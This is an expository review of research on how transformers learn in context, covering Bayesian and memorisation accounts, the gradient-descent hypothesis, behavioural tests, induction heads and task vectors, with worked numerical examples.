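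Take three yes-or-no variables A, B and C, where each copies the previous one 90% of the time. If A is yes, C is yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose the trained model gives the truth nine-tenths of the weight for neighbours, so that it estimates each copying probability at 0.86. Going through B, it gets 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76. Asked directly, it says 0.50. In general the squared error of the stepwise estimate, averaged over the sampled steps, is the direct one multiplied by (1 − λ)², where λ is the weight on the truth that survives the whole chain. Here λ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the squared error falls by more than 96%. Longer chains leave a smaller λ and a smaller advantage. (The proof also requires the conditional probabilities to sum to one in both directions, which simple copying satisfies.)

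The experiment used more complicated networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training sample listed the values of variables from one neighbourhood, and the researchers made sure that the two variables in each of 25 strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. They tested a 33-million-parameter transformer on those pairs, either directly or after letting it write the values of other variables it selected.

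- With training samples from real neighbourhoods, writing other variables first gave clearly better estimates. In 70% of cases the variables that the model chose accounted for all of the influence between the known variable and the target.
- With samples grouped by the neighbourhoods of an unrelated network, the models mostly fell back on how common each value was overall, and had no reliable steps to chain together.
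- With nearly all variables in every sample, writing steps made little difference.
- Irrelevant variables did not help, so extra tokens alone were not the cause.

For related pairs that had appeared together in local training, direct answers were already almost exact. Architecture can't explain this pattern, because the transformer was the same throughout and only the data changed. Three other transformer designs, from 4 to 87 million parameters, gave similar results.

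Stepwise estimates were better than direct ones only when averaged over more than three sampled chains. With one or two chains they were worse, because a wrong guess at an intermediate value throws off the rest. Local training with written steps also needed less data, matching after about 200 million tokens what direct prediction achieved after about 650 million tokens of complete samples with no pairs kept apart.

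The theorem is wrong on one detail, since it predicts an even split for questions about unseen pairs, while transformers answered with the overall frequency of the target's value. Prystawski and colleagues don't explain this difference. They also say that their findings apply less to prompts that contain worked reasoning, like the tennis-ball example. Their variables need only short chains of inference, so the study provides little evidence about problems such as tracking many swaps, where computation may be the limit even if every fact is familiar.

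### Two ways to predict an urn

These theories leave open whether a network will memorise its training tasks or learn a general method when it could do either. Wurgaft and colleagues studied that choice in three settings, the simplest of which involves drawing coloured balls from urns with replacement. The network trains on sequences from a fixed collection of *D* urns, which the researchers drew from a broader distribution where every mix of colours is equally likely.

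Two Bayesian predictors serve as benchmarks for the network. The memorising predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the training urns. It computes the probability of each urn given the draws so far and averages the urns' contents, weighted by those probabilities. The generalising predictor assumes that every mix of colours is equally likely. If there are *m* colours and *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *C* draws so far were colour *k*, it predicts that the next ball will be colour *k* with probability (*n<sub>k</sub>* + 1)/(*C* + *m*).

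Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and one 10% red. The context is three red balls and one blue.

- The mostly red urn produces this sequence with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729, and the mostly blue one with probability 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009. The memorising predictor is therefore almost 99% sure of the red urn, and its forecast for red is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89.
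- The generalising predictor's forecast is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67.

After 30 red and 10 blue draws, the memorising predictor puts the probability of red at 0.90 and the other predictor puts it at 0.74. If the balls come from the mostly red training urn, the memorising predictor was nearly right after four draws. But its forecast will stay at 0.90 however many balls are drawn, even if they come from a new urn that is 75% red, in which case the other predictor's forecast will approach 0.75.

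The other two settings have the same structure:

| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Weighs up the training urns | Counts the colours in the context |
| Linear regression | Averages the training tasks' coefficients, weighted by how well each fits the examples | Fits a line to the examples by ridge regression, which favours small coefficients |
| Classification of a noisy item | Recalls the labels of similar training items and ignores the context | Copies the labels of similar items in the context |

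The researchers trained small transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks and measured which of two predictors their outputs were closer to. One or the other described the outputs well, except during a short period at the start of training and in intermediate conditions where the outputs fell between the two.

### Loss against complexity

The memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss on the training tasks, so the objective alone would favour it. To explain why networks often generalise anyway, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, with a prior preference for simple ones. After *N* training steps on *D* tasks, the log odds in favour of memorising are

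$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and the last term is the penalty for its greater complexity. The exponent α reflects the diminishing value of further training, β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ is a scaling constant. To estimate complexity, the team wrote each predictor as a short program, added any data it needed, and compressed the result. Unlike the generalising program, the memorising program must include a table of all the urns, which grows with *D*.

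The predicted output is a weighted average of the two forecasts, in which memorising has weight 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−η</sup>). When η is zero, the forecast in the example is 0.78, halfway between 0.89 and 0.67.

This uses the network's outputs but not its weights. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the outputs in 80% of the combinations of *N* and *D*, and kept the other 20% to check the result. They fitted the three constants once for each set of eleven training runs. Across 72 such sets, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the regression outputs on average, matched 92% of classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn forecasts.

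However, the fit was poor in three classification conditions until the team multiplied the estimated size of the generalising program's code by five. Contrary to the theory, networks trained at a constant learning rate often levelled off before they memorised fully. Gradually lowering the rate could fix this, but in one case it worked with an initial warm-up of 500 steps and failed with one of 5,000. The formula's constants also depend on architecture. Wider feed-forward blocks led to more memorising, which the formula captures with a smaller β, but only because the team refitted β for each width.

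### Why in-context learning appears with diversity and can later fade

The formula covers two findings that had seemed separate. In 2023 Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression and found a threshold in task diversity, the number of different tasks in training. Below it the network behaved like the memorising predictor, and above it like ridge regression, which also works on new tasks. The same year Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can be transient. Their network, trained to classify items, first learned to copy labels from the context, then lost the ability with further training.

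Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity penalty dominates, so the network generalises. As *N* grows, the loss term overtakes the penalty and the network starts to memorise. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch,

$$N^*(D) = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks make the memorising program larger. They also shrink its advantage in loss, because a large enough collection of urns covers nearly every mix of colours. Both effects delay the switch. With enough tasks, the switch would come only after training has ended, so a researcher who varies only the number of tasks sees a threshold. One who follows a single network at moderate diversity sees in-context learning appear and then fade. When Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 and 512 urns for up to 10 million steps, the time of the switch did grow faster than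 the number of urns, though the last two points deviated from the predicted curve. If Δ*L* is close to zero, the switch may never happen, which could explain why in-context learning persists in models trained on very varied text.

They also claim to refute Raventós and colleagues, who held that above the threshold further training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. In the new experiments, such networks moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorising one. This shows that the earlier account was incomplete, but not that these networks would eventually lose the general method, since none had done so by the end of training.

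The formula assumes a preference for simplicity without deriving it from how networks train. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, derive the training process exactly, for a single attention layer simplified until its output is linear in its weights. The layer learns regression from *P* prompts, each with its own task. The loss is then a quadratic function of the weights, and along each independent direction *i* in weight space gradient descent follows

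$$z_i(t) = e^{-\Lambda_i t} z_i(0) + \left(1-e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right)\frac{\tilde b_i}{\Lambda_i},$$

where Λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the curvature of the loss in that direction and *b̃<sub>i</sub>* depends on the training data. Directions of high curvature settle quickly and flat ones slowly. With fewer prompts than weights, and no term in the loss that penalises large weights, some directions are completely flat and keep their initial values for ever. Even in this tiny model, then, the objective, data and architecture don't fully fix what the network does on a new task, which fits the differences between identically built Pythia models.

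### Many mechanisms for one forecast

A good fit of this kind explains why training would favour a behaviour. Here, the generalising method is compact and performs nearly as well as a table of many tasks. The fit also rules out any mechanism that would produce different outputs, but many mechanisms remain possible, even for the urn task.

A network could reach 0.67 by counting the red balls, adding one, and dividing by the number of draws plus two. Or an attention head could average over the four positions, which gives 0.75, and a feed-forward block could move the result a third of the way towards one half. The memorising forecast doesn't require a stored list of urns either. With the two urns above, it depends only on how many more red balls than blue have appeared:

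$$p(\text{red}) = 0.1 + \frac{0.8}{1 + 9^{-(\text{red}-\text{blue})}}.$$

A network that has learned this one S-shaped curve gives exactly the same answers as a network that compares the urns one by one, so "memorising" describes only the outputs.

Trained networks do differ in this way. Singh and colleagues' classifiers copied labels with induction heads, and those heads became less important as the ability faded. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same rise and fall in one-layer urn networks that never form induction heads, so induction heads can't explain transience in general. Transience is also no evidence that a network has induction heads. Wurgaft and colleagues say that their account doesn't cover how a network carries out or weighs the two strategies.

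Theorists have the same freedom in choosing a description. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adopts Xie and colleagues' assumptions about training text, but describes in-context learning as kernel regression, which averages the examples' answers with more weight on the examples most similar to the question. Hahn and Goyal's theorems did not imply attention heads, so the researchers had to look inside their own model to learn how it worked. The attention heads in its top layer focused on earlier tokens with the same structural role as the next token, and accuracy on short prompts improved when the researchers restricted the heads to those positions.

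### Testing pretrained models for Bayesian behaviour

Networks trained only on urns may say little about models trained on the web. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested pretrained language models for the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner has if it takes the order of the observations to be irrelevant:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

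The forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one. If the model generates the observations in between, its forecast should stay the same on average, because those observations add no new information. The generalising urn predictor meets this condition. After three red balls and one blue, its forecast for red is 2/3. If it then samples a ball from this forecast, the ball is red with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 5/7, and blue with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is still 2/3.

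Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every model on every task. Given 50 coin flips and asked to continue with 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. When the continuation was 100 flips long, they left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on simple statements about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank too slowly as the number of flips in the prompt grew. The team concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They suggested that instruction training may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse on the coin flips than the largest GPT-3.

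Wurgaft and colleagues argue that this debate should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They argue that a learner that prefers simplicity can rationally generalise even where memorising has the lower training loss. This defends a choice of prior, but the martingale test applies to any prior. Their own formula fails the test slightly when both predictors have nonzero weight, because it doesn't update the weights after each draw. With equal weights in the urn example, one imaginary ball moves the average forecast from 0.778 to 0.782.

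A stronger defence drops the assumption that order is irrelevant. That assumption is false for text in general and for Xie and colleagues' artificial documents, where their transformers' accuracy varied by 10 to 40% when the same four examples appeared in different orders. A model trained on the web might reasonably assign a high probability to a list of coin flips ending soon or turning into something else, and would then fail the test even if it updated correctly from its own prior. Falck and colleagues partly allow for this by keeping most of the continuations short. Their results are good evidence that these models don't predict the data as if they were independent draws from one fixed source, but weaker evidence against inference about a richer hidden variable. The claim that models infer such a variable needs some limit on what the variable can be, because any next-token predictor obeys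 Bayes' rule relative to the distribution over texts that its own predictions define.

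## Behavioural tests of in-context learning

According to one well-known hypothesis, a transformer learns from the examples in its prompt by running gradient descent on them. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates how the error changes with each weight, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A language model's own weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so the procedure would have to train a smaller model that exists only in the activations. The hypothesis is about the model's internal mechanism, but much of the evidence for and against it comes from comparing outputs.

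### One gradient step in an attention layer

The hypothesis owes much to von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who worked out weights that make a single attention layer perform one step of gradient descent. Suppose the small model is ŷ = *wx*, and the prompt contains *N* examples. With step size η and the usual squared error, one step changes the weight by

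$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w x_i)\,x_i .$$

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of zero and a step size of 0.2, the first step raises the weight to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3. The correct answer is 6, since the rule is doubling. A second step would raise the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

The attention layer in the construction is linear, meaning that it leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to one. It multiplies the new input by each example's input to get a score, and uses the scores to weight the examples' outputs:

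$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\,x_{\text{query}}) = 0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3.$$

The answers agree because both are the same sum, computed in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the examples into a weight of 1, then applies it to the query. Attention can instead compare the query with each example first, giving scores of 3 and 6, and never compute the weight. This amounts to a similarity-weighted sum of known answers, close to the kernel regression that Han and colleagues proposed.

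To see whether training finds this solution, the team trained one linear attention layer on random regression tasks, each with ten examples. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions almost exactly matched those of the hand-built layer. Two different algorithms could also match this closely, so the team compared the weights too. After a correction for scale, a layer halfway between the trained and hand-built ones had the same loss as either. Together, the predictions and weights are good evidence of how that one layer works. *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview of the theory, cites a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best possible weights in such a setting perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient differently in different directions.

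Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, and only a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step could match them. Matching five layers required tuning a separate step size and transformation strength for each layer. Averaging trained and hand-built weights now raised the loss, and networks with softmax attention matched the construction less well. Fu and colleagues later argued that transformers behave more like Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error and would reach 6 in a single step here. With so many optimisation methods available, some version will probably fit any network that solves regression problems well.

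### From regression to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested, based on networks trained on regression tasks, that language models learn from prompts by something like gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, replied that even if some weights can perform gradient descent, ordinary training on text may not produce them. The regression networks were trained only on lists of input–output pairs from the same kind of task they were later tested on. Language models are trained on many kinds of text, so the regression results are little evidence about how they learn from a prompt.

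They also compared the constructed weights with LLaMA's. At LLaMA's embedding size, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the construction's matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's own matrices are far less sparse. Another matrix in the construction contains the factor η/*N*, so a supposedly fixed weight would have to change with the number of examples. The sparsity comparison shows only that LLaMA doesn't contain the construction as written, because a model that stored inputs and outputs along other directions in its activations could do the same computation with dense matrices.

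Shen and colleagues' main behavioural test was whether the order of the examples affects the model's output. Order does not affect a gradient step averaged over all the examples. The team gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news-topic classification in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more than when the team fine-tuned the model on the same examples, which rules out an exact match between in-context learning and averaged gradient descent.

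Gradient descent can depend on the order of the examples if it processes them one at a time. With the conflicting examples (1, 2) and (2, 2), the same step size of 0.2 gives a final weight of 0.88 in that order and 1.04 in reverse. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which can both depend on order, and found that in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to it. These results don't rule out a looser version of the hypothesis, in which a gradient step gives some positions in the prompt more weight than others, because such a step would also depend on order.

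The team then compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples also worked poorly. It reached 42% accuracy on news topics, compared with 69% when given 512 examples, and three other datasets showed similar gains. Because the hypothesis allows gradient descent on a small model hidden inside the large one, the team also tried updating a single matrix in a middle or late layer, and again found a gap between prompting and fine-tuning. They couldn't search every possible sub-model, so a hidden learner of some other form remains possible.

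Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested what else the models could infer from it. In-context learning generalised more flexibly overall, although fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation when it belonged to a larger body of knowledge. This is evidence against the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning, but not against the idea that in-context learning performs gradient descent on some other internal model.

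### Similarity scores and untrained networks

Dai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that ordinary language models perform a kind of implicit fine-tuning. Their evidence was partly internal, since they measured whether adding examples to the prompt shifts each attention layer's output in the same direction as fine-tuning on those examples.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the measurement on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and, as a control, on the same network before any training. An untrained network can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another source. The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained model on three of five datasets, the same on one and lower on one. On film-review sentiment, for example, it scored 0.09 and the trained model 0.05, where 1 would mean identical directions.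 They also found that the original calculation rescaled the activations in a way that could give two unrelated random shifts a score of 0.25. A second measure, based on changes in attention patterns, gave the trained model a higher score on three of the five datasets, so the control doesn't account for every similarity.

They also pointed out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas in gradient descent a layer's update also depends on later layers. A version of gradient descent that updates each layer using that layer's own prediction of the next token matched in-context learning better. On average, it raised the first score from 0.10 to 0.17 and the second from 0.27 to 0.34, but both are still low.

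### Weight updates that the model never computes

More recent work has found an exact correspondence between prompts and weight changes. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward block. Let *a* be the attention output for the last token on its own, *a<sub>C</sub>* the output when the context comes before it, and *W* the first weight matrix of the feed-forward block. The smallest change to *W* that has the same effect as the context is

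$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

For instance, let *W* be the single row (1, 4), and suppose the context changes the attention output from (2, 0) to (2, 1). Applying *W* then gives 6 instead of 2. The formula gives Δ*W* = (2, 0), so the new row is (3, 4), which also gives 6 when applied to the old output (2, 0).

Other researchers have shown that weight changes can also reproduce a prompt's effect in more realistic networks. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the designs of Gemma, Llama and several other model families. The researchers tested it on Gemma 3 with prompts such as a request for a Martian weather forecast from an annoyed robot. The modified model's output probabilities without the prompt were nearly identical to the original model's with it, but the researchers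 had to recompute the weight changes for every new token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) derives a version for every position and layer in an older transformer design and tests it on linear regression.

However, the formula is an algebraic identity that holds for any prompt, including one with no task in it, and for any weights, including random ones, so it can't explain why trained models learn from examples and untrained ones don't. Dherin and colleagues say that the model never computes the update. They also show that adding tokens one by one produces updates in the form of gradient descent, but concede that this follows from algebra, because one can write down a loss whose gradient would produce any given series of changes. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many updates would give the same output.

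Dherin and colleagues tested whether the updates in a trained network resemble learning. In small transformers trained on regression, the updates pointed in much the same direction as fine-tuning updates and reduced the error in a similar way. When they replaced attention with a recurrent network, the updates failed to settle as the context grew. They suggest this is why recurrent networks learn poorly in context. But Xie and colleagues found that an LSTM, which is also recurrent, learned better in context than their transformers, so not all recurrent networks learn poorly in context.

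### Agreement with simple classifiers

Another approach is to train simple classifiers on the examples in a prompt and see which one a language model agrees with. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models with logistic regression, which learns by gradient descent, and with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar examples. They used six text-classification datasets, and every method saw the same examples, chosen for their similarity to the test item. Accuracies with ten examples on two of the datasets were:

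| Method | News topics (AG News) | Film-review sentiment (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 88% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen-7B | 88% | 93% |

On news topics, the language models mostly chose the same labels as both classifiers. Across the datasets, the models agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which Narnoli and Surdeanu take as evidence that attention works more like a vote than like gradient descent. When the examples were less relevant to the test item, agreement fell and the language models did better, probably because they had already learned something about the task.

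The slight preference for nearest neighbours is weak evidence. If the ten articles most similar to a test article are nearly all about sport, almost any reasonable method will answer "sport", so agreement between methods on such articles does little to distinguish them. There is also no difference between voting and gradient descent in the simplest case, where the attention sum can be read as either.

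Narnoli and Surdeanu also cite evidence for the other side from Zhou and colleagues (2025), who found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones. Models that learned from their errors would show this effect, because a surprising example produces a larger error. But a Bayesian account explains it equally well. Rare examples also have more influence on the generalising urn predictor, which only counts colours. After three red balls and one blue, another blue ball moves its forecast twice as far as another red one.

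### Memorised text or a general procedure

A broader question is whether in-context learning uses any general procedure at all, or mostly recalls patterns from the training text. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built tests from random tokens, which no model could have memorised. In the simplest, the model saw ten random tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again, and had to produce the target. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters got this right nearly every time. Harder versions gave the largest one, with 12 billion parameters, more trouble:

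| Task | Accuracy of Pythia-12B |
|---|---|
| Produce the target after a repeated pattern | 99.9% |
| The same, with ten different random tokens interrupting the pattern each time | 70.7% |
| Infer from examples to copy the first of four tokens | 77.8% |
| Infer from examples to copy the second | 22.4% |
| Infer from examples to copy the third | 29.7% |
| Infer from examples to copy the last | 90.1% |

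Accuracy on the simple copying task was also lower for rarer tokens. The team estimated rarity from the order in which the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, created them, since it tends to create common tokens first. For the largest model, the correlation between a token's place in this order and accuracy was −0.76. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training and then persisted.

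Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm that works on any tokens. Pure memorisation is ruled out because recalling stored text can't produce the right answer for a random sequence. The models also don't behave like such an algorithm, but a general copying circuit could still be at work inside them. Networks get less training on rare tokens and may represent them less distinctly, so an induction head could apply the right matching rule but still select the wrong earlier token.

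### When chain of thought lowers accuracy

Chain of thought can also interfere with in-context learning. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on nine datasets in which the model must infer a rule from input–output pairs and apply it to a new input. The tasks included transforming grids of symbols, translating into an invented language and changing lists of numbers. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on average, and the drop grew with the number of examples in the two datasets where the team varied it. The examples contained no worked steps, so this result doesn't contradict those of Yang and colleagues or Hahn and Goyal, which concern examples that do.

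The team tested two explanations for why written reasoning lowered accuracy. One was that it puts more distance between the examples and the answer. When models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down before answering, accuracy generally fell as this text got longer. Moving a model's reasoning in front of the examples raised accuracy substantially, though not to the level of direct answers. Distance is therefore part of the cause. On two datasets, however, irrelevant text did less harm than the models' own reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must have hurt as well.

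The second explanation was that models are bad at putting the rule into words. They were worse at stating the correct rule than at applying it once they had it. Yet on one of the language tasks they answered 16.65% of the questions correctly with chain of thought, although they could both state and apply the rule in only 5.32% of cases. Zheng and colleagues infer that the model uses both explicit reasoning in the text and implicit pattern recognition like that behind direct answers, and that the implicit process often leads to the correct answer when the stated rule is wrong.

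Psychologists use similar patterns, called dissociations, to argue that two abilities depend on separate systems. Here the pattern shows that information can reach the answer directly from the examples or through the written rule, but not that different parts of the network handle these two paths. The examples remain in the prompt while the model writes, so the same attention heads could read both the examples and the reasoning, and a wrong rule would be misleading context. A single mechanism working on a longer and less reliable prompt would explain the lower accuracy, the effect of distance and the correct answers after wrong rules.

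The evidence for rescue is also indirect. The team counted a case as implicit success if the stated rule was wrong but the model got the same question right when answering directly. This shows that the model could answer without the rule, but not that it did so when it wrote out its reasoning. A wrong rule can also give the right answer by luck, as "add two" does when the true rule is doubling and the input is 2. Establishing separate mechanisms would require disabling a component and finding that direct answers get worse while the model can still use a written rule, or the reverse.

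The finding may also be out of date. The three reasoning models in the study, o1-mini, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, all date from early 2025 or before, and they did no better overall than ordinary models answering directly. Later models may well be better at working out rules in writing.

### What matching outputs can rule out

A mismatch in outputs can refute an exact claim. For example, LLaMA-7B's outputs depend on the order of its examples, so it doesn't run averaged gradient descent on them. A match is much weaker evidence, as shown by a recent experiment that compared three ways of teaching a model the same task.

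In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave large AI models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The large models, called editors, saw 16 examples of a task, such as finding antonyms or doubling a number. The editors had to change the small model's weights, without using gradient descent, so that it could do the task with no examples in its prompt. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the small model on the same examples, and tested the original with the examples in its prompt.

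The successfully edited models gave the same output as the prompted model on 83–85% of test items, and the fine-tuned models did so on 81–83%. When the prompted model was wrong, the edited models repeated its wrong answer 12–20% of the time and the fine-tuned models 13–18%. These rates are too similar to tell which models had learned by gradient descent.

A wider test, in which the researchers reworded the prompt as a question and answer, did separate them. The prompted model still got 89% right, while a model with a small fine-tuned update got 48% and the models edited by Claude Fable 5.1 got 13%. The editors had often installed units that respond only to the original format. This brittleness came mostly from the editors' goal. When they knew that four wordings would count towards the score, average accuracy across wordings rose from 32% to 78%. Behaviour on new inputs can therefore rule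 out mechanisms that the original test left open, but the researchers had to inspect the weights to find out what the editors had built. In most of the runs they analysed, the editor's main strategy was to add the shift that the examples would have caused in the small model's activations.

Some mechanisms, such as the two ways of computing the attention sum, give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. Changing the network's internals could. For example, if a researcher changed a stored weight from 1 to 2, the network's prediction for an input of 3 would become 6. A network that compares the query with each example has no such weight to change.

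## Switching off and transplanting parts of trained models: in-context learning

Researchers use ablation and activation patching, mostly on attention heads, to find the parts of a trained model that in-context learning depends on. Whatever a model learns from the examples in a prompt has to pass through these heads to reach the answer.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

If a text begins A B C A, an induction head makes B more probable as the next token, because B followed A last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit behind this, which needs two heads in different layers. Every head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies.

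1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. Position 2 now represents B and also the fact that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 4 represents the current token, A. Its keys represent the token before each position, so the best match is position 2.
3. The head copies the value at position 2, which represents B, and this raises the score of B as the next token.

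One layer is not enough, because in the first layer the key at position 2 can only reflect B itself. The circuit works for any tokens, including sequences that never occurred in training, but it can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that had just formed induction heads became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

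Tracing this circuit in the weights of a large model is hard, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time, and make that token more probable. Heads can meet this definition in different ways. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a second method, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

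### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads perform most in-context learning, even in large models. They included heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They measured in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve in the course of a text, a quantity now called the token-loss difference:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

where *L<sub>i</sub>* is the average loss on the *i*-th token. (They subtracted the other way round, but in this form a higher number means more in-context learning.) Their evidence came from 34 models and had six parts:

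| Evidence | Models | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form in the same short period of training in which the token-loss difference jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4 | Up to 13 billion parameters | Correlation |
| If each key can mix in the key of the previous token, one-layer models learn in context too, and two-layer models do so earlier | One and two layers | Causal, by changing the architecture |
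| Ablating induction heads lowers the token-loss difference | Up to six layers | Causal |
| Some heads that copy random tokens also translate or match categories | 13 billion parameters | Examples |
| The weights show how the circuit works | Two layers, no feed-forward blocks | Analysis of the weights |
| Small and large models have similar training curves | All sizes | Extrapolation |

In the small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with those blocks, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive that induction heads produced most of the in-context learning, and they had no ablations for the full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed at the same time in training as in-context learning improved, and the two changes could have a common cause.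 Models may learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other circuits. The large models also had only about 15 saved checkpoints each, so the timing is rough.

Later ablations in larger models confirm that induction heads matter for repeated patterns, including some that simple copying can't handle. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a head that attends equally to everything that followed "San" can't predict which name should come next. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on sequences of random tokens with this kind of ambiguity and found later-layer induction heads that learned to attend to the right successor. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion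 parameters to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of it could still predict some of the sequence.

They also ablated a single head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that attends to the previous token. The induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but almost never to those from the correct context. The ablated head must therefore supply more than the identity of the previous token.

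### Carrying a task into a prompt without examples

After seeing other countries and their capitals in a prompt, a model can complete "Australia:" with "Canberra". Copying alone can't explain this, because "Canberra" isn't in the prompt and the examples only show which task to perform. In 2023 two teams independently found that a single vector can encode the task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models examples in the form "input → output", followed by an unrelated input and an arrow. They recorded the activations at that last arrow in a middle layer, which they called a task vector. Then they ran the model on a new input and arrow, without examples, and replaced the arrow's activations with the task vector. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10–20% when they had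 neither examples nor a task vector. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list but the vector came from a prompt about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified heads that supply this information. For each task *t* they averaged every head's output over prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer *y*:

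$$p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a_t) \;-\; p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

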